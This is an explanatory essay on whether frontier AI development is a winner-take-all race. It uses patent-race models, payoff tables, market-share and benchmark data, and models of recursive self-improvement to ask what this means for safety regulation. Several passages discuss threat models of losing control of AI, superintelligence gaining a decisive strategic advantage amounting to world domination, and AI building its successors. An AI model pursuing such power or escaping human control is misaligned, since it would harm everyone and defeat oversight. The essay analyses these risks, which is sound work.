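# Whether AI development is a winner-take-all race, and what that means for safety regulation

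## The argument in three steps, and what each step needs to be true

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached is a frontier developer. Politicians, executives and researchers often describe the contest among frontier developers, and between the American and Chinese governments, as a race, and many of them draw a conclusion about law from that picture. Their argument has three steps:

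1. Developers compete for a prize that depends on who is first.
2. Early leads compound, so a few winners gain outsized power.
3. Each developer therefore cuts safety work that costs it time, and developers resist, evade or outrun the laws that would make them do it.

Opponents of regulation use the argument to show that a rule merely gives the lead to someone else, while supporters use it to show that only a rule that binds everyone will work. One step can be false while another is true. A real race might end with five healthy competitors, and one company might come to dominate without skimping on safety.

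### Where the argument comes from

Economists worked out the logic of such races in the 1970s and 1980s, with patents as their example. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms that each pay for research and then wait to see who finishes first. The winner gets the whole value of the invention, V, and the others get nothing. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, writes the expected payoff of firm i in this kind of model as

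xᵢV / (r + X) − c(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the firm's research effort, X the effort of all the firms together, c(xᵢ) the cost of the firm's effort and r the rate at which firms discount money that arrives later.

Take V = 100, let a unit of effort cost 1, and let delay cost nothing (r = 0). A firm's chance of winning is then its share of the total effort. With two firms, each spends 25 and expects to clear 25. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own spending. A firm that went up to 30 would expect to clear about 24.5, and one that went down to 20 about 24.4. Both would do better if each spent 5, since each would still have an even chance of winning and would expect to clear 45. With four firms, each spends 18.75 and total spending rises from 50 to 75.

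Loury's general result is similar. With more rivals, each firm spends less, but the invention arrives sooner. Each firm still spends more than would be best for all of them, because it ignores how its own effort affects the others' chances. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society.

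In these early models no firm can pull ahead, because a firm's past research doesn't improve its chances today. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such a contest is hardly a race, and used a model in which experience builds up. If the follower can never overtake, it quits even when the leader's head start is tiny. If research passes through separate stages, or firms see each other's progress only after a delay, the follower may leapfrog the leader, and both keep competing while they are close. The head-start result holds only if the prize is too small to pay for two research programmes run to the end, a condition that matters for AI. If the prize is large enough for both, the follower has no reason to drop out.

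Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, applied the idea to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a term for AI far more capable than people. In his account, the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overrule all rivals, including states. (A reader in the discussion under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives Bostrom's own test as advantages sufficient for "complete world domination".) Careless AI developers might also bring disaster on everyone, whereas the patent racers only wasted money. *Superintelligence 28*, a later part of the guide, summarises what Bostrom called a race dynamic, in which several projects are close, the first will gain a great deal, and all of them may therefore sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom also modelled this formally with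 Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) combines the two traditions. It models two firms that profit from better technology but, by advancing it, raise the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Drew Fudenberg also co-wrote the 1983 paper on leapfrogging.

### How much being first is worth

In a race, the reward depends on the order of arrival as well as the quality of the product. In ordinary market competition, a firm that arrives a month late with an equally good product can still earn about as much as the firm that came first. Vickers, borrowing Partha Dasgupta's terms, calls races "tournament" competition and ordinary competition "non-tournament". In a winner-take-all race, the extreme case, the first to arrive gets nearly the whole reward.

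Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100:

| Split between first and second | Gain from being first | Value of raising one's chance of winning from 50% to 60% | Kind of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 10 | Winner-take-all race |
| 60 / 40 | 20 | 2 | Mild race |
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 | Ordinary competition |

Suppose skipping a safety test raises one developer's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but costs it 5 in expected repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. Skipping the test is then profitable under the 100/0 split and loses money under the other two.

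The pressure to hurry depends on the size of the prize as well as how it is split. A prize of 500 divided 60/40 leaves a gap of 100 between first and second, the same as in a winner-take-all race for 100. So even if AI development is not winner-take-all, the pressure to hurry may still be large. The gap is smaller when there is a fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the leader by learning from the leader's models, methods and staff.

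### What each step assumes

The first step requires that the race have a finish line and that the reward jump for whoever reaches it first. President Donald Trump expressed this view as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that line alongside a US congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as competent people.

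In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott, a former American diplomat who later worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, doubts that AI development has a finish line. He points out that the space race had clear milestones, such as orbit and the moon landing, whereas AI improves continuously, nobody agrees on what AGI is, and the advantage of moving first may be short-lived. This is a stronger argument against a single finish line than against a series of smaller races, in which whoever has the best model each quarter signs that quarter's customers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues cite, questions whether China is racing at all. He traces the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations tied to the United States. Rendall and colleagues think the claim could still come true if Beijing starts to believe it and responds.

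Step two holds only if a lead grows faster than rivals can copy it and technical superiority turns into power over other people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asserts both in "The Free World Must Prevail", a section of *Situational Awareness*, where he writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned the first link in the 2014 discussion under Grace's post. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize everyone else's. The political scientist James Fearon questions the second link. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that countermeasures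 could stop a superintelligence from finding an enemy's missile submarines or building a leak-proof missile defence, as some analysts fear it might, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If either man is right, step two fails in its strong form, though a weaker version about ordinary market dominance could survive.

Step three holds only if safety work slows the developer down and the developer judges that the gain from saving that time outweighs the danger. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think governments could make the same judgment. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

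Fudenberg and Koh give a conditional reason for doubt. In their model, each firm weighs the proportional rise in profit from going a little further against the added risk of disaster. Once the added risk is larger, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too, so the technology doesn't go past that point in any equilibrium. But it always goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it. The limit also holds only if firms observe each other instantly and are sure of each other's rationality. If news travels slowly enough, or firms distrust each other enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

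Katzke and Futerman (2024) raise a different objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then a race defeats its own purpose because it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. This is a reason to think racing is unwise, but it doesn't show that rivals will refrain, because two players can each act sensibly and still reach an outcome that both dislike.

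### Two games, and what each means for regulation

Whether that happens depends on the payoffs. Suppose developers A and B compete for a winner-take-all prize of 100, and each can slow down for safety or speed up. If both slow down, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 50. If only one speeds up, it wins. If both speed up, each again has an even chance. Speeding up risks a disaster that wipes out the prize, and the risk is the same whether one developer speeds up or both do, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the leader's technology counts.

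With a 20% danger, the expected payoffs (A's first) make a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **A speeds up** | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

If B slows down, A gets 80 by speeding up and 50 by slowing down. If B speeds up, A gets 40 by speeding up and nothing by slowing down. Each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to speed up and get 40 each, although each would get 50 if both slowed down.

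Raise the danger to 60% and the same prize produces an assurance game:

| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **A speeds up** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Now A prefers to slow down if B does (50 versus 40) and to speed up if B does (20 versus 0). There are two Nash equilibria, one where both slow down and one where both speed up. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and A should slow down only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

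If the prize is split 100/0, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the danger passes 50%. A 60/40 split lowers that threshold to about 17%, because a lone racer has less to gain. A smaller premium for being first can therefore make cooperation possible at levels of danger where a winner-take-all prize would prevent it.

The case for regulation depends on which game developers are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down is worthless by itself, since each side gains by breaking it. A limit that binds every competitor and carries a penalty helps. If every violation is penalized, a penalty above 40 makes slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does; if inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to exceed 80. In the assurance game, a promise may be enough, provided each side can check that the other is keeping it. A law in that case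 helps largely through inspection and shared information, and a penalty above 20 is enough to remove the bad equilibrium if every violation is penalized.

Public remarks by two chief executives fit the assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh open with an exchange at Davos in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Executives can make such remarks without committing to a pause, and an agreement between two developers does not bind a third. Rivals may also disagree about the danger. If A puts it at 20% and B at 60%, A speeds up whatever B does, and B, seeing this, speeds up too.

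Step three also has a gap. Both developers do better under a common rule than in the race, with 50 rather than 40 in one game and 50 rather than 20 in the other, so the race alone gives them a reason to ask for regulation. If they resist it, there must be another cause. The rule may bind one developer but not its rival, or a developer may think the danger is small. A developer may also expect to win. At a 20% danger, a leader with more than a 62.5% chance of winning expects more than 50 from racing, and would oppose a rule that put it back on level terms with its rival.

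### Companies, states and three different prizes

A government can impose a common rule on all the companies in its country, but no authority can do the same for states. Rendall and colleagues consider races to the bottom among states much harder to regulate for that reason. The two contests also interfere with each other. A national law may resolve the problem among a country's own companies, but critics, including the Trump administration, warn that it gives foreign competitors an advantage. The EA Forum's *AI race* entry notes that a race between governments, unlike one between private firms, could also make war between great powers more likely.

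People who talk about winning usually have one of three prizes in mind. The first is commercial leadership, meaning customers and revenue, which several firms can share. The second is automated AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI. The hope or fear is that this leads to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones, so that a lead of months might widen on its own. The third is military and political power, which in the extreme case means a decisive strategic advantage. This prize comes closest to the 100/0 row of the table, because two rivals cannot both overrule each other. The three-step argument often relies on the military prize for its urgency but uses examples from commercial competition. Two companies can compete hard for the same customers without either being close to having the power to overrule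 a state.

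## Whether the market for frontier models tends toward a few firms

The commercial version of step two is that a few firms will dominate the market for AI models. People who make that claim often conflate whether there are few firms, whether there is one winner, and whether the same firm stays ahead. These questions can have different answers. Three companies can share a market for decades with a different leader every year, and a monopolist can lose its whole market to a newcomer. Only a single winner would produce anything like the 100/0 split that makes a race most dangerous.

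*Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), the latest version of a paper first circulated in 2023, makes the best-known economic case for concentration. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra accept that competition among the leading developers is fierce, but argue that the industry's costs could still lead to concentration. In their account, economies of scale and scope may favour ever fewer firms, the market may "tip" toward one or two of them, and AI developers may merge or ally with the companies that own the chips, the data and the customers.

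### Why size helps

A developer spends a great deal to train a model and comparatively little to run it for one more customer. Let F be the fixed cost of research and training, c the cost of serving one more unit, and q the number of units sold. The average cost of a unit is then

AC = F/q + c

which falls as q rises. Scope adds to the effect, because the same model can edit text, write software and help with medical diagnosis, so one training bill is spread over several industries.

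Anthropic's accounts give realistic magnitudes. The company listed its shares in November 2026, and its prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and $8.95 billion spent on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express, in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Suppose that half of the computing bill, about $4.5 billion, paid for training and research and the other half for serving customers. (The split is a guess.) Call a unit whatever amount of service sells for $1. Anthropic then sold 16.3 billion units, and c was about $0.27. A rival that spends as much on training but sells less faces very different costs:

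| Units sold in half a year | Fixed cost per unit | Average computing cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | $1.13 | $1.40 |
| 8 billion | $0.56 | $0.83 |
| 16.3 billion (Anthropic) | $0.28 | $0.55 |
| 32.6 billion | $0.14 | $0.41 |

At a price of $1, a developer needs to sell about 6.2 billion units to cover its computing costs. The smallest firm in the table has an equally good model but loses 40 cents on each dollar of sales. These figures leave out about $8 billion of salaries and other expenses, which is why Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million.

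Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it for less than two or more firms could. Any market with this cost formula meets that definition, because a second firm would have to pay F again. But the definition doesn't determine how many firms can survive. If customers buy M units in total at price p, at most M(p − c)/F developers of equal size can cover their computing costs. With M at 40 billion units per half-year and the figures above, that limit is six. If training costs then rise tenfold while the market only triples, the limit falls to one.

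How many firms survive depends on whether training costs or sales grow faster. Korinek and Vipra have reason to worry about training costs. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their research from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, says that developers have increased the computing power behind frontier models about 4.1-fold a year for 15 years. Lately, though, sales have grown faster. Anthropic's computing bill was 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later, because revenue rose 14-fold while the bill rose less than fourfold. At least for now, the growing market is making room for more firms. That would reverse quickly if sales slowed while developers kept spending more on each new model.

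INET compares the market of late 2024 to textbook Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until price equals the cost of producing one more unit. In the example, that price would be $0.27, which covers none of the training cost. Prices this low benefit customers, but they can also drive out any developer whose investors stop covering its losses.

### Money, users and existing products

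The need for capital and chips keeps newcomers out. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion from its listing and a private sale of shares, and had committed about $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. These commitments equal roughly 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter pace, though only about $70.7 billion fell due within a year of September 2026. Hardly any start-up could sign such contracts.

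The companies already competing differ less in how much money they can raise. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's commercial lead "could be fleeting", pointing to Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reported that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in the autumn.

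Rivals also rent each other computing power. The investment firm InterCapital describes a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use the data centres of SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Google, another rival, supplies Anthropic with chips and owned 13.7% of it after the listing. That stake weakens Google's motive to withhold chips, since Google profits when Anthropic does well, but it could still withhold them if its interests changed.

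A leading firm could extend its lead by learning from its users. A better model attracts more users, their use generates data, and the data improve the next model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop using the ratio of the strength of learning from data (η) to the rate at which the data lose their value (μ_D). Several firms can coexist when this ratio is below a critical value, but above it the market moves toward natural monopoly. The paper argues that training on people's ratings of answers and on model-generated data has pushed the industry past that value.

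OpenAI's history doesn't fit that claim well. By late 2025 ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, yet OpenAI's share of business use had dropped from 50% in 2023 to 25%, behind Anthropic's 32%, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). If user data decided which firm leads, the company with the most popular chatbot should have gained ground. Perhaps data from casual conversations does little to improve a model at the programming work that businesses pay for. If so, Anthropic may now be benefiting from the feedback loop in a way that OpenAI didn't.

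Evidence on switching costs is thin and mixed. Businesses that build products on a developer's API (application programming interface, the connection through which their software calls a model) "all lament high switching costs", according to R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*. To switch, they have to rewrite instructions, repeat tests and retrain staff. But Anthropic warned investors that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract and could cut or stop their spending, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Its five biggest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports. A customer of that size can justify spending a few months of engineering work on changing supplier if another model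 is clearly better or cheaper.

Bundling, by contrast, favours companies that already have other products. A firm that sells office software or cloud computing can add its own model at little extra charge. A developer can also favour its own applications over those of companies that depend on its model, for instance by giving them slower or more expensive access. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) works out when this is profitable. Its analysis assumes one dominant supplier, whereas the market in April 2026 had three major enterprise API providers. A company that gets poor terms from one can switch to another, unless all three behave the same way. Bundling is therefore a better reason to expect Google and Microsoft to stay in the market than to expect any one company to dominate it.

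### How followers keep up

Fast followers can usually train a model for less than the leader's costs above, because they can skip the experiments that failed. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation copies what the stronger model can already do, so it should be more useful for catching up than for getting ahead.

Estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, give some idea of the saving. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 66 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train, though Epoch labels that estimate speculative. V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released eight months later, took about 9.7 trillion trillion and scored almost the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. If a follower's whole fixed cost shrank in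 the same proportion, to a seventh, it could break even on about 0.9 billion units in the earlier example instead of 6.2 billion. The real figure would be higher, because staff and failed experiments cost money too, and a model eight months old can't command the price of a new one. But at half the price the follower would still need only 2.8 billion units.

When a follower publishes its model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and modify it, other companies can sell the same model without paying to train it. Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the strongest open model available and found the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. Under a stricter test, which required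 the open model to outscore the one it was catching up to, the lag was six months.

The average gap in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since September 2024. Epoch adds that its estimates of the gap may be too low, because open models do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed laboratories do not always release their best work. The supply of open weights also depends on companies continuing to release them. Alibaba published many of its earlier models but offers its stronger Qwen3.7-Max only through an API.

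Falling prices are part of the case against Korinek and Vipra's argument. OpenAI cut the price of its models' output by 92% between March 2023 and October 2024, according to INET. It has since lowered prices again on its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts might follow, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) takes falling prices as a sign that models are becoming a commodity. It predicts a market like the electricity grid, with several providers, prices near cost and most of the value going to users.

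That paper describes the market as of March 2026, but its description doesn't fit Anthropic's accounts for the same half-year well. Anthropic kept 45 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for computing, including training, so it was not selling a commodity at cost. Prices have come closest to cost for older and weaker models. Buyers still pay well for the newest ones, which gives developers a reason to reach each new level of capability first.

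### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 lead changes up to June 2026. Since then, the median model has led for about seven weeks, and none has led for 100 days. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a lead change, even one within the margin of error.

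It also counts models rather than companies, and a company keeps its lead when its new model beats its old one. Grouping the scores in Epoch's table by company gives a rather different result. From September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, to June 2026, OpenAI's models held the top score for all but about six weeks. Google led for three weeks in the spring of 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for another three that November and December with Gemini 3 Pro. When o1 came out in December 2024, it scored at least 6 points higher than every other company's best model, a lead of about five months of progress. In 2026 OpenAI's lead ranged from about a week in February to about four months in late April.

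This calculation is sensitive to how Epoch fits the index. In one edition, GPT-5.5 Pro still leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points in June 2026. ProPakistani, a news site, reported another reading in which Fable 5 led by one point. Later, when the top score had reached 174, Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counted 12 times since March 2023 that the record had passed from one laboratory to another.

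The scores in Epoch's June table, converted at 14 points a year, show how closely the field was bunched:

| Developer | Model | Score | Approximate distance behind the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1 week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 months |
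| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 months |

The margins of error are too wide for the order in the middle of the table to mean much. But xAI is at the bottom even though its parent had enough computing power to rent some to Anthropic, so the chips a developer needs to lead are evidently not enough on their own.

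Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) puts OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2025 at about $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $1 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. OpenAI told investors in October that its annual rate had reached $50 billion, according to an unnamed source cited by The Paypers via Reuters. This comparison probably overstates Anthropic's lead. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) notes that Anthropic reports revenue gross, before partners take their cut, while some rivals report it net. Still, no plausible correction would restore anything close to OpenAI's earlier five-to-one lead.

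OpenAI fell behind Anthropic among business customers even though OpenAI usually had the highest-scoring model during that period. So a lead on general benchmarks doesn't reliably turn into a lead in sales. The Tech Portal attributes Anthropic's rise to its strength in programming, where it had 42% of business use.

### Market shares and the chips underneath

Antitrust authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. American agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the industry and got about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, equivalent to eight or nine equal-sized firms. The largest provider had a 19% share. This is the strongest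 measured evidence against the view that model developers form a tight oligopoly.

The data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers reach many companies' models through one connection. It attracts people who like to use several suppliers, so its figures almost certainly overstate how much customers in general spread their business. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of the activity there in July 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the American companies' revenue. Akimitsu calls the number a proxy.

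Applying the same formula to the Tech Portal's shares of business use in 2025 (Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%) gives at least 2,049, and 2,578 if one company had all the rest, both above the American threshold. The Tech Portal gives no source for its shares, so neither figure deserves much confidence. OpenAI's 50% share in 2023 would alone have contributed 2,500 points, which suggests that this part of the market has become no more concentrated since then, and perhaps less.

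Concentration is far higher among the suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment:

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models (OpenRouter) | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators (the main processors) | 86% | not available |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
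| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

TSMC is a chipmaker in Taiwan, which has 92% of the capacity for making the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

Akimitsu points out that when the price of an input rises by 1%, the cost of the product rises by that input's share of total cost. For a mineral such as gallium, the share is tiny, and the danger is losing the supply altogether. Computing, by contrast, made up 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, so a 10% rise in the price of computing would have raised the company's costs by nearly 6%. Chip suppliers can therefore take a large part of the industry's profit even if developers compete hard with one another, and the company that comes closest to a monopoly in AI may be one that trains no frontier models.

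A bottleneck that every developer shares limits how much all of them can build, but it gives one an advantage only if the supplier favours that developer. So far, the large suppliers have mostly backed several developers. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Nvidia and TSMC were among the companies that bought shares in Anthropic's private sale. Chipmakers have reason to support several developers, because selling to five gives them more bargaining power than selling to one.

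### Few firms, without a single winner

The evidence supports the first of the three propositions, that there are few firms, if the market is defined as the newest models and the business customers who pay the most for them. Two or three companies have most of that market, and joining them is now very expensive. The wider market, which includes older and open-weight models, has about a dozen suppliers and costs much less to enter.

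It does not support the second. No developer has come close to taking nearly all of the reward. OpenAI came closest to a dominant position in 2023, but that position eroded within two years. The third is harder to judge. OpenAI kept the top benchmark score for most of the period from late 2024 to mid-2026, by margins of about a week to five months or more, but still lost its lead in revenue. A company can evidently stay near the front for years, though staying first in the market has been much harder.

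None of this refutes Korinek and Vipra, who already described fierce competition and were forecasting what might follow it. Their forecast would be much more plausible if sales growth slowed while training costs kept climbing, or if the leading firms found a way to stop others from learning from their models. They also raise the possibility of recursive self-improvement, which could end the pattern of the past three years.

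For now, the commercial rewards look more like the earlier example's 60/40 split than like winner-take-all. Anthropic's $68 billion a year and OpenAI's $50 billion are a split of about 58 to 42. If the $18 billion difference came from being first, raising a developer's chance of being first from 50% to 60% would be worth about $1.8 billion a year. That could tempt even a developer that doesn't expect the winner to dominate the world. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which the Korea Times described as a move to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the time, Anthropic's chief executive was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

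## Whether automated AI research could make a short lead decisive

In the market for AI models, a lead of a few months has not been enough to shut rivals out. Recursive self-improvement could change that, because an AI model, unlike most products, can help make its own successor. If the leader's model can do research that the follower's can't, the leader's next model may come sooner, and the one after that sooner still. The military version of the race argument depends heavily on this possibility. Rendall and colleagues describe how an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid climb to AI far beyond human ability, could give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals.

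### How the loop works

When Anthropic built its first models, between 2021 and 2023, its staff wrote their code by hand, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Later they pasted in short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents, models that write and edit whole files on their own. Each change handed over part of the work of building the next model. The loop has four steps:

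1. A developer trains a model, and its researchers use it to write software, run experiments and look for better training methods.
2. The better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that the developer needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability.
3. The next model is therefore more capable for the same computing budget, or arrives sooner.
4. That model does a larger share of the research, and the cycle starts again.

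People disagree about when this loop counts as recursive self-improvement. A July note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, collects the definitions in use. Some count any loop in which models help build better models. Others require growth faster than exponential, or a loop with no humans in it.

The leading developers are already doing it by the broadest definition, but Anthropic, at least, is not by the last one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that today's AI can't build its successor without people but may be able to in the near future. Whether a short lead becomes decisive depends less on full autonomy than on whether the loop makes progress keep accelerating.

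### When progress speeds up by itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if the developer adds no staff or computing power. In simplified notation, the condition is

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is a percentage response to a 1% increase:

- a is how much the rate of discovery rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, leaving aside any help from AI.
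- b is how much the rate of discovery rises when AI capability rises by 1%.
- c is how much AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

The value of *a* shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *a* were 1, a fixed staff could improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, so steady growth takes ever more research effort. The loop through AI, *b* × *c*, has to make up the difference between *a* and 1.

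Suppose a is 0.4 and c is 1. If b is 0.5, the total is 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% longer than the one before because AI's help doesn't fully offset the growing difficulty. If b is 0.8, the total is 1.2, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take 10.4 and 9.1 months.

These numbers may not stay constant. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, since progress jumps and then stalls at the stage that AI can't improve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but can reach only the lowest apples. Once it has picked those,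 it can't add to the harvest until someone builds a taller robot.

### The same path, three months apart

According to Amodei, only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and Chinese models seldom trail theirs by more than six months to a year. So suppose developers A and B follow exactly the same path, with B three months behind. Whatever A can do today, B can do in three months. If capability doubles every D months, A is ahead by a factor of

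2^(3/D)

That factor is about 1.2 with a doubling every 12 months, 1.4 with a doubling every six months, and 8 with a doubling every month.

One measure of a model's capability is its time horizon, the length of job, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete in half of its attempts. If B's model has a time horizon of 40 hours, A's has one of about 48 hours in the slow case and 320 hours, or eight working weeks, in the fastest. The fastest case comes from Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which analyzes the unusually large jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It explores a scenario in which the time horizon doubles every month, but warns against putting much confidence in extrapolations from so little data.

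The gap also widens if progress keeps speeding up. Let capability after t months be 24/(24 − t), so that the first doubling takes 12 months, the second six and the third three:

| Month | A's capability | B's capability | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 times |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.3 | 3 times |
| 23.25 | 32 | 6.4 | 5 times |

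This path approaches infinity at month 24, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion. Real growth can't reach infinity, so the curve has to flatten at some point. If it flattens at the last row of the table, B reaches A's level three months later, closing the gap.

So even an intelligence explosion doesn't make a lead permanent on its own. A's better model speeds up A's research today, but B gets the same help three months later. A gains a short period in which it is far ahead, and that lead is decisive only if A can use the period to do something B can't undo.

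Faster progress can make an unchanged lead look larger on benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that scores on its index rise by 14 points a year, so a three-month lead equals 3.5 points. If everyone moved twice as fast, the same lead would equal 7 points. The leader would seem to be pulling away, even though its rival was still three months behind.

### What stretches the lead, and what shrinks it

A's lead in months grows only if A finishes each stage of research faster than B later does. If a stage takes A nine months and B 12, a three-month lead becomes six. If B copies enough of A's work to finish in nine months a stage that took A 12, a three-month lead disappears.

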